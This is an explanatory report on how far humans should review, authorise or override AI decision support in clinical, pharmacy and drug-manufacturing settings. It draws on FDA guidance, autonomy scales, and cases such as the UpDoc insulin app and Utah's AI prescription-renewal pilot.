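# Human-in-the-loop design requirements for AI decision support in clinical and pharmaceutical settings

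## Decision support in clinics, pharmacies and drug manufacture

Decision support is software that gives professionals information or recommendations for decisions about a patient or a medicine. Examples range from a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test to a program that searches a brain scan for signs of a stroke. Hospitals, pharmacies, drug manufacturers and the agencies that monitor side effects all use it. A growing share of it relies on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that infers from its input how to produce a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Lawmakers and professional bodies generally ask that a human remain in charge of the result.

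Many antibiotics leave the body in the urine, so the standard dose can build up to a harmful level in the blood of a patient whose kidneys work poorly. But too small a dose leaves the infection only partly treated. A doctor can work out a suitable dose from the drug's label, the patient's weight and a blood test of kidney function. A program can do the same calculation, or a more elaborate one, and suggest a dose within a second.

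### The main kinds of system

The simplest design is the rule-based alert. People write the rules in advance, usually from drug labels and clinical guidelines. The software compares a new order with the patient's record and warns the prescriber or pharmacist if a rule applies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives examples in its January 2026 guidance, transcribed by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). One program warns that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain type of beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways. Another flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, also a heart drug. A rule for an antibiotic might trigger a warning if a doctor orders the standard dose for a patient whose kidney function is below a certain level. A pharmacist who doubts the warning can look up the label.

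A risk score takes several facts about a patient and returns a number, typically the probability of some event within a stated time. One program in Innolitics' transcript estimates the risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Another estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Some scores are short published formulas, while others come from models with thousands of learned parameters that nobody can check by hand. The doctor still has to decide what to do about the score. A 12% risk of further kidney damage from a given antibiotic dose may be acceptable for a life-threatening infection but not for a mild one.

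Image-reading software takes a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide and returns a mark around a suspicious area, a measurement, a count or a diagnostic label, which a radiologist or pathologist usually reads beside the image. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that classifies plasma cells, a type of white blood cell, in bone marrow samples. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, requires abnormal plasma cells of common origin to make up at least 10% of the marrow's cells, so a small counting error near that threshold can change the diagnosis.

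The newest kind is the assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to generate text. A clinician can give it a question, a set of notes or a whole patient record, and it responds in prose with a summary, a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. It may answer the same question differently on different runs. It can also produce false statements that read as coherent and convincing. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together experts from regulators, industry and universities, singles out this risk in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). Asked about the antibiotic, an LLM might write a well-argued paragraph that recommends the dose for healthy kidneys.

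These assistants have nonetheless become good at some medical reasoning. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 series outperformed physicians on six reasoning tasks, including assessing new emergency patients and planning their care. The o1 models date from 2024, so current models may well do better on such tasks. Thomas Buckley, one of the study's lead authors, pointed out that doctors also examine patients and look at images, and he called for clinical trials. Written test cases also supply the relevant facts, which someone on a ward would have to collect.

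### Places of use

On wards and in clinics, decision support helps with diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The time doctors have to weigh its advice varies widely. A doctor choosing between physiotherapy and a surgical referral for long-standing back pain can consider the software's suggestion overnight, but must act at once on an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

A doctor usually enters a prescription and a pharmacist checks it before the medicine reaches the patient. Software may warn either of them about drug interactions, allergies or duplicate prescriptions. A reviewer is the clinician, pharmacist or other qualified person who judges the system's output, so the antibiotic order has two reviewers. Two reviewers provide less protection than it seems if both rely on the same software suggestion.

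In drug manufacture, the reviewer never meets the patient, and one wrong decision can affect every package in a batch. A camera system may inspect filled vials for cracks or floating particles, and other software may track temperature and pressure during production to predict whether a batch will meet its specification. Manufacturers must follow quality rules called Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), and the EU plans to add an annex on AI to them. ECA Academy's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* explains that the draft excludes LLMs from critical GMP applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reassessing that limit because respondents to a 2025 consultation saw promise in the technology, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

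In pharmacovigilance, companies and authorities collect reports of suspected side effects from medicines already on the market. Staff sort incoming reports, enter the data, check their quality and assess whether the medicine could have caused the event. CIOMS attributes the growing workload to new products and wider use of medicines, with a further surge during the COVID-19 pandemic. Since the late 1990s, regulators and drug monitoring centres have used simple statistical programs to find drugs and symptoms that appear together in reports more often than expected. Newer software finds duplicate reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, and the Swedish Medical Products Agency uses a program to triage individual reports. The consequences of an error vary widely. A missed duplicate among millions of reports harms hardly anyone, whereas late recognition of a serious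 side effect in a widely used medicine could harm many people.

### In the loop, on the loop and fully autonomous

The same dosing program can operate under different levels of human oversight. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The program suggests an antibiotic dose, and no order exists until the doctor signs it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The program would place the order, and a pharmacist monitoring orders on a screen could stop or change it. Under full autonomy, the program would set the dose and send it to the infusion pump with nobody assigned to watch.

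The two arrangements differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If the doctor in the loop is called away, the patient waits for the antibiotic, whereas if the pharmacist on the loop is called away, the patient receives whatever dose the program set. Requiring approval therefore risks delay, while relying on intervention risks an unnoticed error. Which is worse depends on the decision. A few hours without an antibiotic can be dangerous in sepsis but may matter little for a minor skin infection.

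Definitions of human-in-the-loop vary somewhat. CIOMS uses the term for a decision that results from interaction between human and machine, and human-on-the-loop for a machine's own decision or result that a human then checks. A pharmacist who checks a finished dose calculation before releasing the drug could fit either description. Under the stricter definition of human-in-the-loop, which requires human approval before the output takes effect, this pharmacist is in the loop.

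Even the strict definition sets no standard for the quality of the approval. A doctor who signs the antibiotic order satisfies it whether she recalculates the dose or never looks at the kidney test. Independent review also requires the reviewer to check the basis of the recommendation well enough to decide by her own judgement. This check matters because people tend to over-rely on automated output, which is known as automation bias.

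Laboratories have accepted something close to full autonomy for narrow tasks. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told TechTarget that as a student he counted blood cells under a microscope, which took 30 minutes to an hour per sample and produced many errors. A machine now does the count more accurately than he did. No one recounts each cell, though a doctor still decides what the count means for the patient. One step can therefore be autonomous even when the treatment decision that follows is not, so a claim that a system has a human in the loop is hard to assess without knowing which step it refers to.

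### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

How much checking a system needs depends partly on how often it misses problems and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a hospital tests a program that warns when an antibiotic dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. Pharmacists check 1,000 prescriptions by hand and find 50 doses that are too high. The invented counts below compare their findings with the program's warnings.

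| | Dose too high | Dose acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the program catches (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right (40 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 89.5%).

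Accuracy is the figure that most easily misleads. A program that never issued a warning would be right about all 950 acceptable doses and wrong about the 50 dangerous ones. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the real program's, even though it would protect no patients. Gitau describes the same effect in bone marrow samples, where plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells at first assessment. Software can reach a high accuracy by classifying the other cells correctly and still miss many of the plasma cells on which the diagnosis depends.

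In the table, 95 of the 135 warnings are false alarms, so about seven in ten warnings interrupt the pharmacist needlessly, even with a specificity of 90%. The hospital could reduce false alarms by setting the program to warn only in more extreme cases, but the program would then probably miss more than ten dangerous doses. The right balance depends on the use. Screening generally favours high sensitivity, while a test that confirms an existing suspicion may call for a different compromise.

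All three measures also depend on having a correct answer to compare against. The drug's label provides a reasonable standard for a dose, but experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells under a microscope, sometimes enough to change the diagnosis. As Gitau argues, 94% accuracy against such expert judgments means that the software agrees with a particular group of experts 94% of the time, which is a weaker claim than being right 94% of the time. An average can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. If most of the ten missed overdoses in the table were in very old patients, none of the three percentages would show it.

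### Who asks for a human, and why

American, European and international bodies do much to shape the rules. The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support falls outside the legal definition of a device. One condition is that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The EU's legislators, the European Parliament and the Council, adopted the AI Act in 2024, which places AI-based medical software in a high-risk class that requires human oversight. The EMA, which evaluates medicines for the EU, and the FDA jointly published ten principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). These include making AI "human-centric by design" and testing the complete system, including how people and software work together. The World Health Organization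 (WHO) cannot legislate, but it issued guidance in 2021 with six principles for AI in health, according to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021).

The most obvious reason to keep a human in the loop is that the software makes mistakes. David Liebovitz, a physician at Northwestern Medicine, told TechTarget that AI might perform well only in mainstream cases and misinterpret data from more vulnerable groups. Performance can also decline after installation because patients, data or medical practice have changed since the developers tested the system. This decline is known as drift.

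Human reviewers may also have information that the software lacks. For example, a dosing program may use the morning's blood test, while the nurse knows that the patient has passed almost no urine since then, which suggests that the kidneys are failing and the suggested dose is out of date. According to Liebovitz, current systems also miss tone of voice and body language. This argument supports review only by someone who has the missing information, so a pharmacist who sees only the same blood test as the program would add much less.

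If the antibiotic damages the patient's kidneys, the patient can ask the doctor to explain and can hold her or the hospital responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when software is involved in the decision. Gitau asks whether it falls on the clinician who accepted a recommendation without enough scrutiny, the developer of an overconfident model or the institution that installed it without safeguards, and finds the question unresolved. Mingels and Penders (2026) analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Sixteen interviews in one country cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a human signature may assign responsibility to someone poorly equipped to carry it.

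The last reason is patients' rights. The first of WHO's six principles is the protection of human autonomy, which Government Technology's *World Health Organization Releases AI Guidelines for Health* interprets as requiring humans to make medical decisions. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* connects the principle to the patient's dignity and ability to make informed decisions. A patient who would accept a higher risk of kidney damage for a better chance against the infection needs to discuss this with someone who can then change the dose.

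These reasons do not all require a human at the same point. A second program or a regular audit might catch many dosing errors without anyone approving each order. A hospital could accept responsibility for a system whose individual outputs no doctor sees. Missing context and the patient's wishes are stronger reasons to have a person at the bedside, but a signature alone does little for the patient, whoever signs. What must the doctor who signs for the antibiotic be able to see, check and refuse? Do professionals carry out these checks, and refuse when they should, on a busy day with software that is usually right? When they do not, what else must protect the patient?

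## Supporting a decision and replacing it

Software supports a decision when a qualified person uses their own judgement to decide what happens to the patient and treats the output as one piece of evidence. It replaces a decision when the action follows from its output without any qualified person judging the case. Many arrangements fall between the two, because someone approves the output but gives it little thought. For example, a doctor's signature on an antibiotic order shows that she approved the dose, but not whether she chose it herself or just accepted the program's recommendation.

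### Execution, authorisation and influence

Arguments about clinical software often conflate three separate questions: who may carry out an action, who authorises it for a particular patient, and how strongly the software's output influences the choice. When an infusion pump automatically delivers an antibiotic after a nurse confirms the rate, a machine carries out the action and a person authorises it. Under a standing order, a nurse might give whatever dose a program calculates, so a person carries out the action but no prescriber has judged the dose for that patient. A doctor who writes every order by hand may still copy the program's number each time. She then authorises and carries out the action herself, but the program has almost total influence over the choice.

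Authorisation can also vary in scope. A doctor can approve one dose, a treatment plan for one patient, or a rule for every patient on the ward. Approving a plan or a rule commits her to doses she may never see.

A hospital can check the software's settings to see who authorises a decision and who executes it. The software's influence on the decision is harder to establish because it depends on what reviewers would have done without the advice.

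### The American legal test

US law draws a line of its own in order to settle which software FDA regulates as a medical device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
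2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device and may need FDA's permission before sale.

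In its guidance of 29 January 2026, FDA interprets Criterion 3 to mean that software may inform or influence a professional's choice but may not replace or direct her judgement. A list of treatment options passes, whether or not it is ranked. A single specific diagnosis or treatment generally fails because FDA regards it as a directive. An antibiotic program that ranks three suitable dosing schedules could therefore pass, while one that returns only "750 mg every 12 hours" would normally fail.

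FDA makes an exception where only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software meets all the other conditions, the agency intends not to enforce the device requirements, a practice known as enforcement discretion. This policy is non-binding, so it gives developers less security than the statutory exemption.

The guidance illustrates the exception with pairs of similar programs. FDA would leave alone the program, mentioned earlier, that estimates the risk of future heart attacks, but would regulate it if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. FDA would also leave alone a program that recommends one particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use, but not if the program also analysed spectroscopy data, which record how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose the infection.

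In both programs, the regulated version gives advice no more forceful than the unregulated one. The versions differ in urgency in one program and in the type of data in the other. A doctor has little time to question a 24-hour warning, and she cannot read raw spectroscopy data as she can read a list of symptoms. A single recommendation is thus tolerated where the doctor has a realistic chance to check it, which Criterion 4 addresses.

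The exception is difficult to apply in practice because the developer must largely judge in advance, for patients it knows nothing about, that only one option is appropriate. Several antibiotics may suit an infection until a patient's allergy rules out all but one. In a further example, FDA accepts a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but doesn't specify a probability.

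The agency first issued this version of its policy on 6 January 2026. On 29 January, it reissued the document with a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making. This is the last revision listed in Innolitics' transcript.

Device status is a poor guide to whether software replaces a decision. A sepsis alarm leaves all treatment decisions to the doctor, yet FDA counts it as a device because its output is specific and urgent. Software that gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals is also a device, even if the advice is modest. The criteria are also based on what the software is for, not how doctors use it on a busy ward, where they may scrutinize a ranked list no more than a single answer.

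### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) presents a five-level scale that starts from the action. It classifies a task together with the action it leads to, within a particular workflow, so the same product can be at different levels in two hospitals. The antibiotic program could be at any of the five levels.

| Level | Name | What the antibiotic program would do |
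|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the kidney test beside the dosing table from the drug's label |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggest a dose, which the doctor may then order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fill in the order, which takes effect when the doctor signs |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Change the dose within limits that the doctor set beforehand |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the treatment over several days and adapt its approach as the patient responds |

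The level depends on who may execute the action and whether a human authorises each case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the action reaches and how adaptable its scope is, but these add description without changing the level.

Suppose the program calculates a dose of 750 mg every 12 hours for a patient with weak kidneys. If it displays this dose and the doctor writes the order herself, the program operates at A1. She has to enter a dose either way, so choosing 500 mg takes no more effort than choosing 750 mg.

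If the program instead prepares the order and leaves it for her signature, it works at A2. Liu and Liu require her authorisation at this level to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The calculation is the same, but accepting it is now the easiest option, because she can agree with one click and has to open the order and change it to disagree.

At A3, the doctor might allow any dose between 500 and 1,000 mg, and the program would adjust it after each blood test without her approval. The width of this range determines how much of the decision she has handed over. A range of 700 to 800 mg would allow only small errors, while the wider range would let the program double the dose. If the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples, the upper limit would cap each dose, but the program could still give too much for several days.

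A1 and A2 keep a human in the loop. A3 is human-on-the-loop if a pharmacist watches the changes and can reverse them. If nobody watches, the program is fully autonomous within its limits.

For systems with delegated authority, Liu and Liu propose a written scope of practice stating what the software may do and under what conditions. They pair it with a safety case, a structured argument that links this authority to evidence from the place of use and to the remaining risks. When a supporting condition fails, the hospital should withhold the action, move the system down a level or suspend it. For example, if the laboratory's data feed broke down, the antibiotic program could drop from A3 to A1. They regard greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may permanently remain the right level.

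The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether different people would classify the same system alike. The boundary between A2 and A3 is less clear in practice than on paper. At A2 someone must authorise each case, which A3 does not require. That authorisation must also be informed, and a doctor who signs without looking does not meet this requirement. Whether her system really works at A2 therefore depends on her behaviour, which no software setting records.

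### Screening, insulin and repeat prescriptions

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. In autonomous screening, software analyses photographs of the retina and returns a result without an eye specialist reading them. Because the software analyses medical images, it fails Criterion 1 and is a device in the United States.

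Here, "autonomous" describes the analysis, and American billing codes use the word similarly. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* explains that the American Medical Association, a doctors' association that maintains the codes, classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous according to how much of the clinical work the algorithm performs. The classification does not specify who acts on the result.

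If the clinic refers every patient with a positive result to an eye specialist, who examines the eye and decides on treatment, the software supports the specialist's decision, and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. If the result is negative and the clinic sends the patient home until the next screening, no specialist sees the photographs, and the software has replaced a specialist's judgement that the eye is healthy. A missed case can get worse before the next screening. On Liu and Liu's scale, a negative result belongs at A3 if it automatically closes the case, but it is only advice, at A1, if a doctor considers the patient's history and sets the next appointment. Breast screening raises the same issue when AI sorts scans by how much human reading they need.

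UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to a listing by Innolitics (2025). FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the clinician, patient and software divide the work. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting doses, the blood sugar targets, and the instructions for blood sugar that is too high or too low. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice, by text or through a connected meter. The software then computes the next instruction from the clinician's settings. It may also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, according to physician Rajiva Gupta's *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* in Hindustan Times.

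UpDoc is at A3 because no clinician approves the individual dose, even though the patient rather than the software gives the injection. The clinician still keeps unusually close control because the dosing logic is deterministic, so the same readings and settings always produce the same dose. She could write much the same rule on paper for the patient to follow at home. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes the product as AI conversation around a deterministic core. By that account, the LLM talks with the patient but does not calculate the dose. It could still cause a wrong dose by recording a spoken reading of 180 as 80, because the rule would then be applied correctly to a false number.

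FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin system, after reviewing software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely. The clearance summary lists only "Not applicable" under clinical studies. The clearance therefore supports the claim that UpDoc follows the clinician's plan, but it provides no new evidence that patients end up with better blood sugar. FDA also approved in advance certain changes that the company may make later, including a new maximum for the dose that clinicians can configure. All such changes must keep the dosing logic deterministic. A hospital that relies on preset limits therefore needs to know who can change them.

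The law firm McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool, partly because state laws govern who may practise medicine. Utah has relaxed such rules for one company, the start-up Doctronic. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 6 January 2026) describes the pilot as the country's first state-approved program in which AI may "legally participate in medical decision-making". Doctronic's system evaluates patients' answers and renews existing prescriptions without a clinician taking part in real time, but it cannot start a new drug, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. It covers conditions including high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease (Medical Economics, 2026). The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* reports that renewals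 last 30 to 90 days, exclude controlled substances and go to a clinician if the system detects a concern.

Of the three systems, this one most plainly replaces a decision. The software issues the renewal and no doctor authorises the individual case, so it belongs at A3. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as routine, guideline-based work that slows clinics down. A doctor originally chose the drug for the patient, but renewing it depends on whether anything has changed since then, and the software now makes that judgement.

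A patient who takes a blood pressure drug might answer every question honestly without knowing that last week's kidney test was abnormal. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot on 20 April 2026, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The office compared the benefits of access with the information that clinicians across the country routinely have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the pilot makes care worse, but it is less helpful for deciding whether care is good enough, since busy clinics may also renew prescriptions with too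 little information.

Doctronic claims that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). That figure does not measure agreement on prescription renewals. Even a 99% match on renewals would prove little if only one request in 100 needed a change, because a program that approved every request would also match 99% of the time.

The memorandum of 6 May described the pilot as "currently operating". The agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), Doctronic and the state's licensing division has a term of 12 months from signing. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology dates the start to October 2025, so the original term would end in October 2026. If the term is counted from the January announcement, it would end in January 2027.

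### Advice that reviewers nearly always follow

In Utah nobody signs the individual renewal. But if a doctor signed every renewal that the software proposed, would she be making the decision? One argument holds that she would not:

1. Whatever determines the action makes the decision. If a different output would have led to a different action, the output determined it.
2. When a reviewer follows nearly all advice, a different output would nearly always have led to a different action.
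3. Her approval, by contrast, almost never changes the action. Nearly every patient would have received the same treatment if the software had acted alone.
4. Therefore the software makes nearly all the decisions, and the signature only records them.

Knight comes close to this conclusion about American health insurers in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*. A large insurer's system may produce thousands of recommendations a day on claims and eligibility. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, scan the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. Knight argues that the insurer's rules and data have already shaped much of the decision by then, and that "a signature isn't the same as a decision". The health software company CureIS Healthcare produced the article, which includes no measurements of reviewers' behaviour. Knight considers clinical care different because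 stakes tend to be high but volumes lower, so a physician has time to examine the patient's situation and the evidence.

The usual reply is that a reviewer may agree with the advice often simply because it is good. Two competent doctors who examine the same patient separately will often choose the same antibiotic dose, and neither has decided for the other. This reply disputes premise 2, that the reviewer would also have followed different, worse advice. If she has mostly seen good advice, her record of agreement cannot show how she would have responded to worse advice.

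A doctor's rate of agreement with the program is a poor measure of how many of its errors the doctor catches. Suppose the program suggests 1,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong. One doctor approves them all, so she agrees 100% of the time and lets all 20 errors through. A second doctor checks each dose and rejects only 18 of the wrong ones, so he agrees 98.2% of the time and lets two errors through. A third rejects 30 correct doses on a hunch and accepts everything else. He has the lowest rate of agreement, 97%, but like the first doctor he catches none of the errors.

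The argument therefore applies to the doctor who signs everything but not to the colleague who checks. Likewise, when all the advice comes from people, a consultant who nearly always accepts a trusted junior's plan still makes the decision if she would have stopped a bad one. To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to examine how reviewers respond to wrong advice, using either known errors or errors planted in a test.

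The reply weakens the case for having a human in every loop. If advice is so good that careful review almost never changes it, review achieves little in most cases, and the doctor's time might do more good elsewhere. Whether the colleague's 18 rejected doses justify 1,000 checks depends on what those doses would have done to the patients. The checks are probably justified for an antibiotic that can seriously damage the kidneys, but may not be for a mild skin cream.

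Some American states require more of insurers than a reviewer's signature on a denial. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial on grounds of medical necessity individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, as Knight reports. Texas's Senate Bill 815 goes further, barring insurers from using AI to make such a denial even "partly", according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The Texas wording could prohibit a recommendation from influencing the reviewer at all, which Arizona allows if the reviewer also judges the case. Such influence is much harder to rule out than sole reliance once the reviewer has seen the recommendation.

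### Granting authority by evidence

The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* reports that its House of Delegates adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should assist physicians, not make decisions autonomously. On 13 October the association also released a non-binding framework for the clinical use of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks themselves. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it rests on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". That authority can grow or shrink as evidence, performance, risk or the technology changes.

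It asks health care providers to work through four matters, which the antibiotic program can illustrate:

- **Function.** The hospital states the task, the patients and the setting, for example adjusting the dose of one antibiotic in adults on general wards.
- **Evidence and risk.** It examines performance, safety, benefit, uncertainty and fit with its own patients, and looks harder where a failure would do more damage. Results from patients with healthy kidneys would not be enough here.
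- **Authority and oversight.** It defines what the program may do and who supervises it, such as changes of up to 10% without approval and a pharmacist's signature for anything larger.
- **Accountability.** It assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The AMA recommends frequent review of the evidence and of the authority based on it. A hospital could start the antibiotic program at A1, compare its suggestions with pharmacists' choices for some months, and allow small automatic changes only if the errors proved rare and minor. If a new laboratory method later made the kidney results less reliable, the hospital would return the program to A1.

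Under this approach, replacement is a matter of degree, and a hospital can reverse it. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It sets no error rate at which a program may change a dose, so two hospitals could apply it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions. The kind of evidence also matters. Gupta cites a 2026 study, based on simulated health records, in which an autonomous system called MIRA reached 87.8% diagnostic accuracy across 311 cases, against 78.1% for physicians. The study supports the claim that the system can diagnose from a record, but a hospital that wanted to let it act would still need to know how it performs when the record is incomplete and what happens to patients after its mistakes.

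Payment could push hospitals towards replacement before such evidence exists. The National Law Review reports that the AMA has also proposed a billing framework under which hospitals could charge for clinical outputs that algorithms generate without a physician's involvement at the point of care. Some codes would be temporary, letting the AMA collect data on benefit and use before making them permanent. Billing eligibility is separate from FDA permission, so a hospital could have a billing code for a program it cannot yet lawfully use. Nursing organisations oppose the proposal because it would let hospitals bill for algorithmic analyses while bedside nurses still could not bill for their own work.

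## What a reviewer must be able to see and check

A reviewer can stop a wrong recommendation only if she can find out that it is wrong. Suppose the antibiotic program suggests the standard dose for an 80-year-old man whose blood contains 1.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Doctors often estimate a man's kidney function with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

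The man has lost weight during a long illness and now weighs 60 kg, but the program uses the 80 kg in his record and gets 44 mL per minute. His current weight gives 33. If the drug's label calls for a lower dose when the result is below 40, the standard dose is too high for him, but the program's result makes it look right.

A doctor who independently reviews this recommendation notices that the recorded weight is too high for the thin man in the bed. She weighs him, repeats the calculation with the correct weight and lowers the dose. She has checked the basis of the recommendation well enough to use her own judgement.

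An explanation may not be enough for her to find the error. The program could accurately explain that it calculated 44 mL per minute and that the label allows the standard dose at that level, and the answer would still be wrong. The explanation helps if it includes the weight and she checks that weight against the patient. An override button lets her reject the dose, but it doesn't help her find a reason to. Signing off requires even less of her, because she can sign without looking at anything.

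### The fourth American criterion

US law comes close to requiring independent review. Under Criterion 4, the software must let a professional review the basis of a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

In its January 2026 guidance, FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information on the screen or in the labelling. Developers may choose another approach that achieves the same aim, and some may need to test with users whether their design works.

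The first item is the software's purpose, including its intended users and patients. If the antibiotic program states that it is meant for doctors and pharmacists who treat adults on general wards, a doctor on a children's ward will know that the suggested dose may not suit her patient.

Developers should also list the medical information the software needs and explain plainly how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be. For the antibiotic program, this would cover age, weight and creatinine. Requiring a weight measured within the past week would have exposed the error in the thin man's dose.

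The third item is a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It should cover the general method (such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning), the data, and the results of clinical studies. A pharmacist might learn from it that the developer tested the program on thousands of patients, only 30 of whom were over 85. FDA wants this description even when the software is complex or proprietary, so a developer can't withhold all of it as a trade secret.

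Finally, the output should show what information the software has and lacks about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. For example, it could include the line "weight last recorded 14 months ago". FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as which patient details met which guideline conditions.

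The first three items barely change between patients, so a doctor could learn them in training. Only the last can alert her to a problem with a specific recommendation.

The work of reviewing a recommendation varies greatly among FDA's examples in Innolitics' transcript. One program lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease, shows how each patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines and indicates which expected details are missing. A kidney specialist could check that in minutes. Another program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that most closely match the patient. Reading the reports properly could take hours, and FDA assumes in this example that the doctor has "sufficient time and training".

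FDA also warns against overloading professionals and recommends putting the most relevant information first. This is sensible, but it lets the developer decide what is relevant. If the developer of the antibiotic program considered weight a minor detail, the reviewer might have to click twice to see the outdated figure.

### Urgent decisions

FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. The agency also believes that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to do nothing because the software gave no prompt.

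Alarms for sepsis or stroke therefore remain medical devices. In effect, this moves the check to an earlier stage. If a nurse cannot examine the basis of an alarm when it sounds, someone else should already have examined how well the alarm performs.

Sepsis makes this rule hard to follow because clinicians need help quickly and have little time to check it. A patient can deteriorate within hours, and the early signs resemble those of milder illnesses. Suppose an alarm sounds for a woman recovering from surgery. The nurse has no time to study how the program combined dozens of measurements, but she can check the woman's temperature, breathing and blood pressure within a few minutes. She hardly needs to verify the alarm first, since a false one would only take up those few minutes. Starting strong antibiotics is a more serious decision, which a doctor can base partly on what the nurse finds.

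An alarm that sends someone to the patient thus leaves more room for judgement than one that prepares an order for drugs. FDA's example doesn't distinguish between the two. With either kind, checking alarms at the bedside can't catch a septic patient the program misses, because the nurse has no alarm to check.

It is unclear how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA moved the time limit from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 but left this question, which dates from the 2022 version, unanswered. The examples in Innolitics' transcript suggest a wide definition, since they include software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, even though a doctor might have a day or more to respond. A developer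 who redesigned a sepsis alarm to give doctors more time might therefore still need to treat it as a device.

The law firm Cooley criticizes the evidence behind the rule in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. The firm says FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one journal article, published in 2004 by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, before smartphones were widespread. Cooley adds that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice.

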